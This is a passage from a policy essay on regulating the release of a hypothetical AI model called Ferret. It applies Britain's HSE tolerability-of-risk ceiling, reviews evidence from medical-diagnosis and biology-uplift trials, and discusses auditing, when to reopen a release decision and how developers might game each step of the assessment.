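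Some benefits have no obvious price. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which concerns models whose weights anyone can download, lists four kinds of benefit: outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and innovation, and the spread of power beyond a few countries and companies. The assessor could roughly price the third but would have to describe the others in words. If those three were the main reason to prefer public release, the assessor should state in the conclusions that they are worth giving up $360 million, so that readers can disagree.

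### A ceiling first, then the benefits

If an assessor combines benefits and risks into a single score, a large enough benefit can justify any risk. A two-stage rule prevents this. The assessor first rejects any option whose risk of catastrophe exceeds a ceiling, however useful it is, and considers benefits only when choosing among the remaining options.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has a similar rule called "tolerability of risk". HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions. A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. In the middle region, people will tolerate a risk for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided that it is properly assessed, periodically reviewed and kept "as low as reasonably practicable". In the bottom region,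 the risk is so small that HSE would not usually ask for further steps to reduce it.

The rule began with nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He thought that evaluations of risk should be based on public opinion, and that people had too little information to form an opinion. The idea of tolerable risk is still central to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) decisions.

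HSE combines the stages because each fails on its own. A fixed limit can push regulators towards unrealistic worst cases and expensive precautions. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk, but HSE believes society regards some risks as unacceptable because the harm is too likely, or too extreme even if it is very unlikely.

HSE's limits on individual risk would be useless for a global catastrophe. Its limit for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, which would permit an average of 800,000 deaths a year if applied to 8 billion people. Even the 1 in a million risk that HSE considers broadly acceptable would permit 8,000.

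HSE's limit for large accidents is more relevant. HSE considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. It based this figure on a past judgment rather than a theory. Ministers had decided that the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames was just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit other kinds of accident, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. An AI regulator could therefore copy the method but would need to justify its own number.

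If the limit on the risk of catastrophe were 1 in 5,000, for illustration, Ferret's public release would fail the first stage because its risk is 1 in 500, ten times too high. Vetted access, at 1 in 10,000, would pass, and in the second stage it beats no release by $560 million. The developer would still have to reduce the risk where practicable. If giving all the defenders physical security keys cost $5 million in total and halved the $40 million of expected harm, the developer would have to do it.

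So far the two-stage rule and the single sum agree. They would disagree if public release led to 20,000 extra repairs, perhaps because thousands of volunteers who maintain free software could use Ferret but would never pass the vetting. Public release would then be worth $1,200 million, and vetted access still $560 million. Public release has the higher value in the single sum, but the two-stage rule forbids it, which gives up $640 million of expected benefit. To reject public release using the single sum, the assessor would have to value the catastrophe at more than about $440 billion instead of $100 billion.

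That drawback may be acceptable, since the people in danger did not consent, and a ceiling stops a developer from justifying a greater risk of disaster with a more optimistic account of the benefits. But the risks of separate models add up, so a regulator would also need a limit for the whole industry and a way to divide it up. HSE similarly assesses all the plant on one industrial site together.

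A ceiling can also block a model that makes the catastrophe less likely. If Ferret's users repaired enough flaws in the power grid to remove a 1 in 200 risk of a blackout, a public release that added a 1 in 500 risk would leave the region safer. The first stage should therefore count reductions in the risk of the same kind of catastrophe, but only with good evidence, such as confirmed repairs to the grid. Otherwise developers will claim that every dangerous model also reduces the risk.

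The rule must also specify which risk estimate has to stay within the ceiling. If the risk from vetted access is probably 1 in 10,000 but could plausibly be 1 in 1,000, it passes on the central estimate and fails on the high one. Since such estimates are unreliable, a regulator could use the ceiling mainly to help set capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

HSE's second stage is narrower than the one proposed here. In the middle region, HSE mostly compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents. For nuclear power stations, HSE examined the safeguards and left Parliament to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

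### Evidence of benefits

Assessors would need much better evidence than the invented numbers above. Medicine has some of the best evidence on what AI can do for people. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced on 22 October that the company's diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, had beaten doctors in a study published in *Science*. MAI-DxO uses other companies' language models to simulate a panel of doctors. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that MAI-DxO gets information about a case in stages. It decides what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests and revises its working diagnosis in light of the results.

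MAI-DxO and the doctors worked through 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and a second set closer to what emergency departments usually see. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference works | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 83% | 36% | 22% |
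| Emergency | 80% | 47% (use of references not specified) | – |

The comparison was fairer than in an earlier version. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) had objected in *AI vs doctors* that the 21 generalist doctors in that version could not use textbooks or consult colleagues. Textbooks and online references helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap. The new study still did not include specialists, who would normally handle such cases.

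A regulator would have two larger reservations. The study used simulated cases and measured only diagnosis, so it can't show whether patients would get better. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, but EconoTimes describes it as another comparison of diagnoses. Researchers at Harvard and the same hospital have already tested an OpenAI model on real emergency cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. But the patients included people the hospital had already treated, so this test also measured diagnosis, not recovery.

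The second reservation is that a new model's benefit should be measured against the best product already available. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which reported the earlier version of MAI-DxO, gave its highest accuracy as 85.5%, 65 percentage points above the doctors' 20%. But o3, an OpenAI model already on sale, scored 78.6% without Microsoft's system, and the tests it ordered cost about the same. MAI-DxO's advantage over the best available product was therefore about 7 points. It could also match o3's accuracy for less than a third of the cost, which may be the more useful improvement. For Ferret, the assessor similarly needs to know how many more flaws defenders repair than they would with last year's model, because a comparison with people who use no AI would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

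### Evidence of danger

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on danger from a trial with a stronger design. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them internet access plus the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges did not know who had used AI.

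The main measure was success in all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded, which was not a significant difference. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

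This is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not make novices ten times as likely to succeed, but poor evidence that it made no difference. The researchers had expected about 19% of participants to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make success harder for a real attacker. On the other hand, participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never gave the models a photograph of their work. More skilled users could have got more help. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over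 the design.

The models tested are also more than a year old. By the time an eight-week trial and months of analysis are finished, the model will often have been replaced. A regulator could use such trials to check how accurately written tests predict what people can do in a laboratory, then apply the findings to newer models.

A trial that compares security teams using Ferret with teams using the best existing model could be faster. Volunteers could also play the attackers on a closed network, using either model. Such a trial could detect a large effect on the success rate of attacks, but not a rise from 4% to 4.08%, because detecting that would take close to a million attempts in each group. It also couldn't show how many criminals will attempt attacks, one of the quantities on which Murray and colleagues' experts disagreed most.

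The FDA requires a drug's benefits and risks to be "sufficiently characterized" before it will conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks, and an AI regulator could require the same before a model's public release.

### Who would assess, and who would check?

The developer knows Ferret best and should pay for the first round of tests, as drug companies do, but it should not be the only one to interpret the results. Ziosi and colleagues describe supposedly external audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope and might have been able to block publication of bad results. They list several remedies. Developers could pay into a common fund, a regulator could assign auditors from a list and rotate them, and auditors could have a legal right to publish critical findings.

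Auditors also need enough access, since studies suggest that testers who see only a model's answers miss some risks. Deeper access to the model's workings and training data makes a leak more likely, so auditors may have to work on secure computers at the developer's premises.

A workable process for Ferret would give each decision to a different body. The legislature would set the ceiling, or tell the regulator how to set it, because the ceiling determines how much danger the public must bear. The developer would submit evidence for every row, and auditors assigned by the regulator would repeat the most important tests. The regulator would then choose among the three options and publish its completed table. It could withhold details that would help attackers, but not its estimates or reasons. The developer could appeal.

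### When to reopen the decision

A permission for Ferret should expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, so that the developer has to ask for a renewal and the regulator does not have to find a reason to intervene. Some events should reopen the decision sooner:

- A competitor releases an equally capable model, or somebody publishes the weights of one.
- Attackers steal Ferret or get into a vetted defender's account.
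- Testers find a trick that defeats the safeguards on many different requests.
- Defenders repair far fewer flaws than expected.

The example gives a figure for the last of these. Vetted access is better than public release only if vetted defenders repair more than 2,400 extra flaws a year, and better than no release only if they repair more than 400. If they have repaired just 500 after six months, the regulator should find out whether the vetting is too slow, the repairs are too difficult or Ferret is less useful than its developer promised.

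Regulators need data to notice any of this. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers disclose little about how people use their models, and that databases of AI accidents mostly depend on volunteers. The regulator could make access to Ferret conditional on reporting, as the REMS for clozapine once made access to the drug conditional on a blood test.

If the options are close, starting with the narrower release makes sense because the developer can widen access later but can't undo what attackers have already learned.

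### How each step could be gamed

A developer that wanted a public release could bend every part of this assessment without telling an outright lie.

| Step | How to game it | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Count all cybercrime, including fraud that has nothing to do with software flaws | Count only damage from the kinds of flaw Ferret finds |
| Best available models | Measure the benefit against an old model and the danger against a rival's newest one | Use the same comparison for both |
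| Added benefit | Count trivial flaws, or flaws that nobody repairs | Count serious repairs that the software's owners confirm |
| Added danger | Test Ferret with poor tools or too few attempts | Let outside testers use the best tools and as many attempts as an attacker could afford |
| Ceiling | Split one release into several, each just under the limit | Apply the limit to all the developer's models together |
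| Conclusions | Compare public release only with no release | Require figures for every practical option |
| Reopening | Choose warning signs that only the developer can see | Let permission expire, and require reports from defenders too |

The trick of measuring benefits against one model and dangers against another is probably the hardest to notice, because each comparison looks reasonable alone. Ferret may find far more flaws than last year's model and add little danger beyond a rival's new one. But if attackers can use the rival's model, many defenders can too, so much of Ferret's added benefit disappears along with the added danger when both are measured against that model.

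Small changes to several estimates can also combine into a large one. To bring public release under the ceiling, the developer has to reduce its estimated probability of catastrophe from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000. If that estimate is the product of three uncertain inputs, cutting each by a little more than half is enough, and the developer could probably find an expert to defend each cut. Auditors can counter this by making their own estimates before they see the developer's and publishing the difference.

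Officials can also bias the assessment in the other direction. A regulator that expects blame for an attack but not for an unrepaired flaw could keep asking for more tests, or always use the most pessimistic estimate. It would help to set a deadline for the decision and to require officials to estimate what defenders lose with each month of delay. In the example, vetted defenders make about 500 fewer repairs, worth $50 million, for every month they don't have Ferret.
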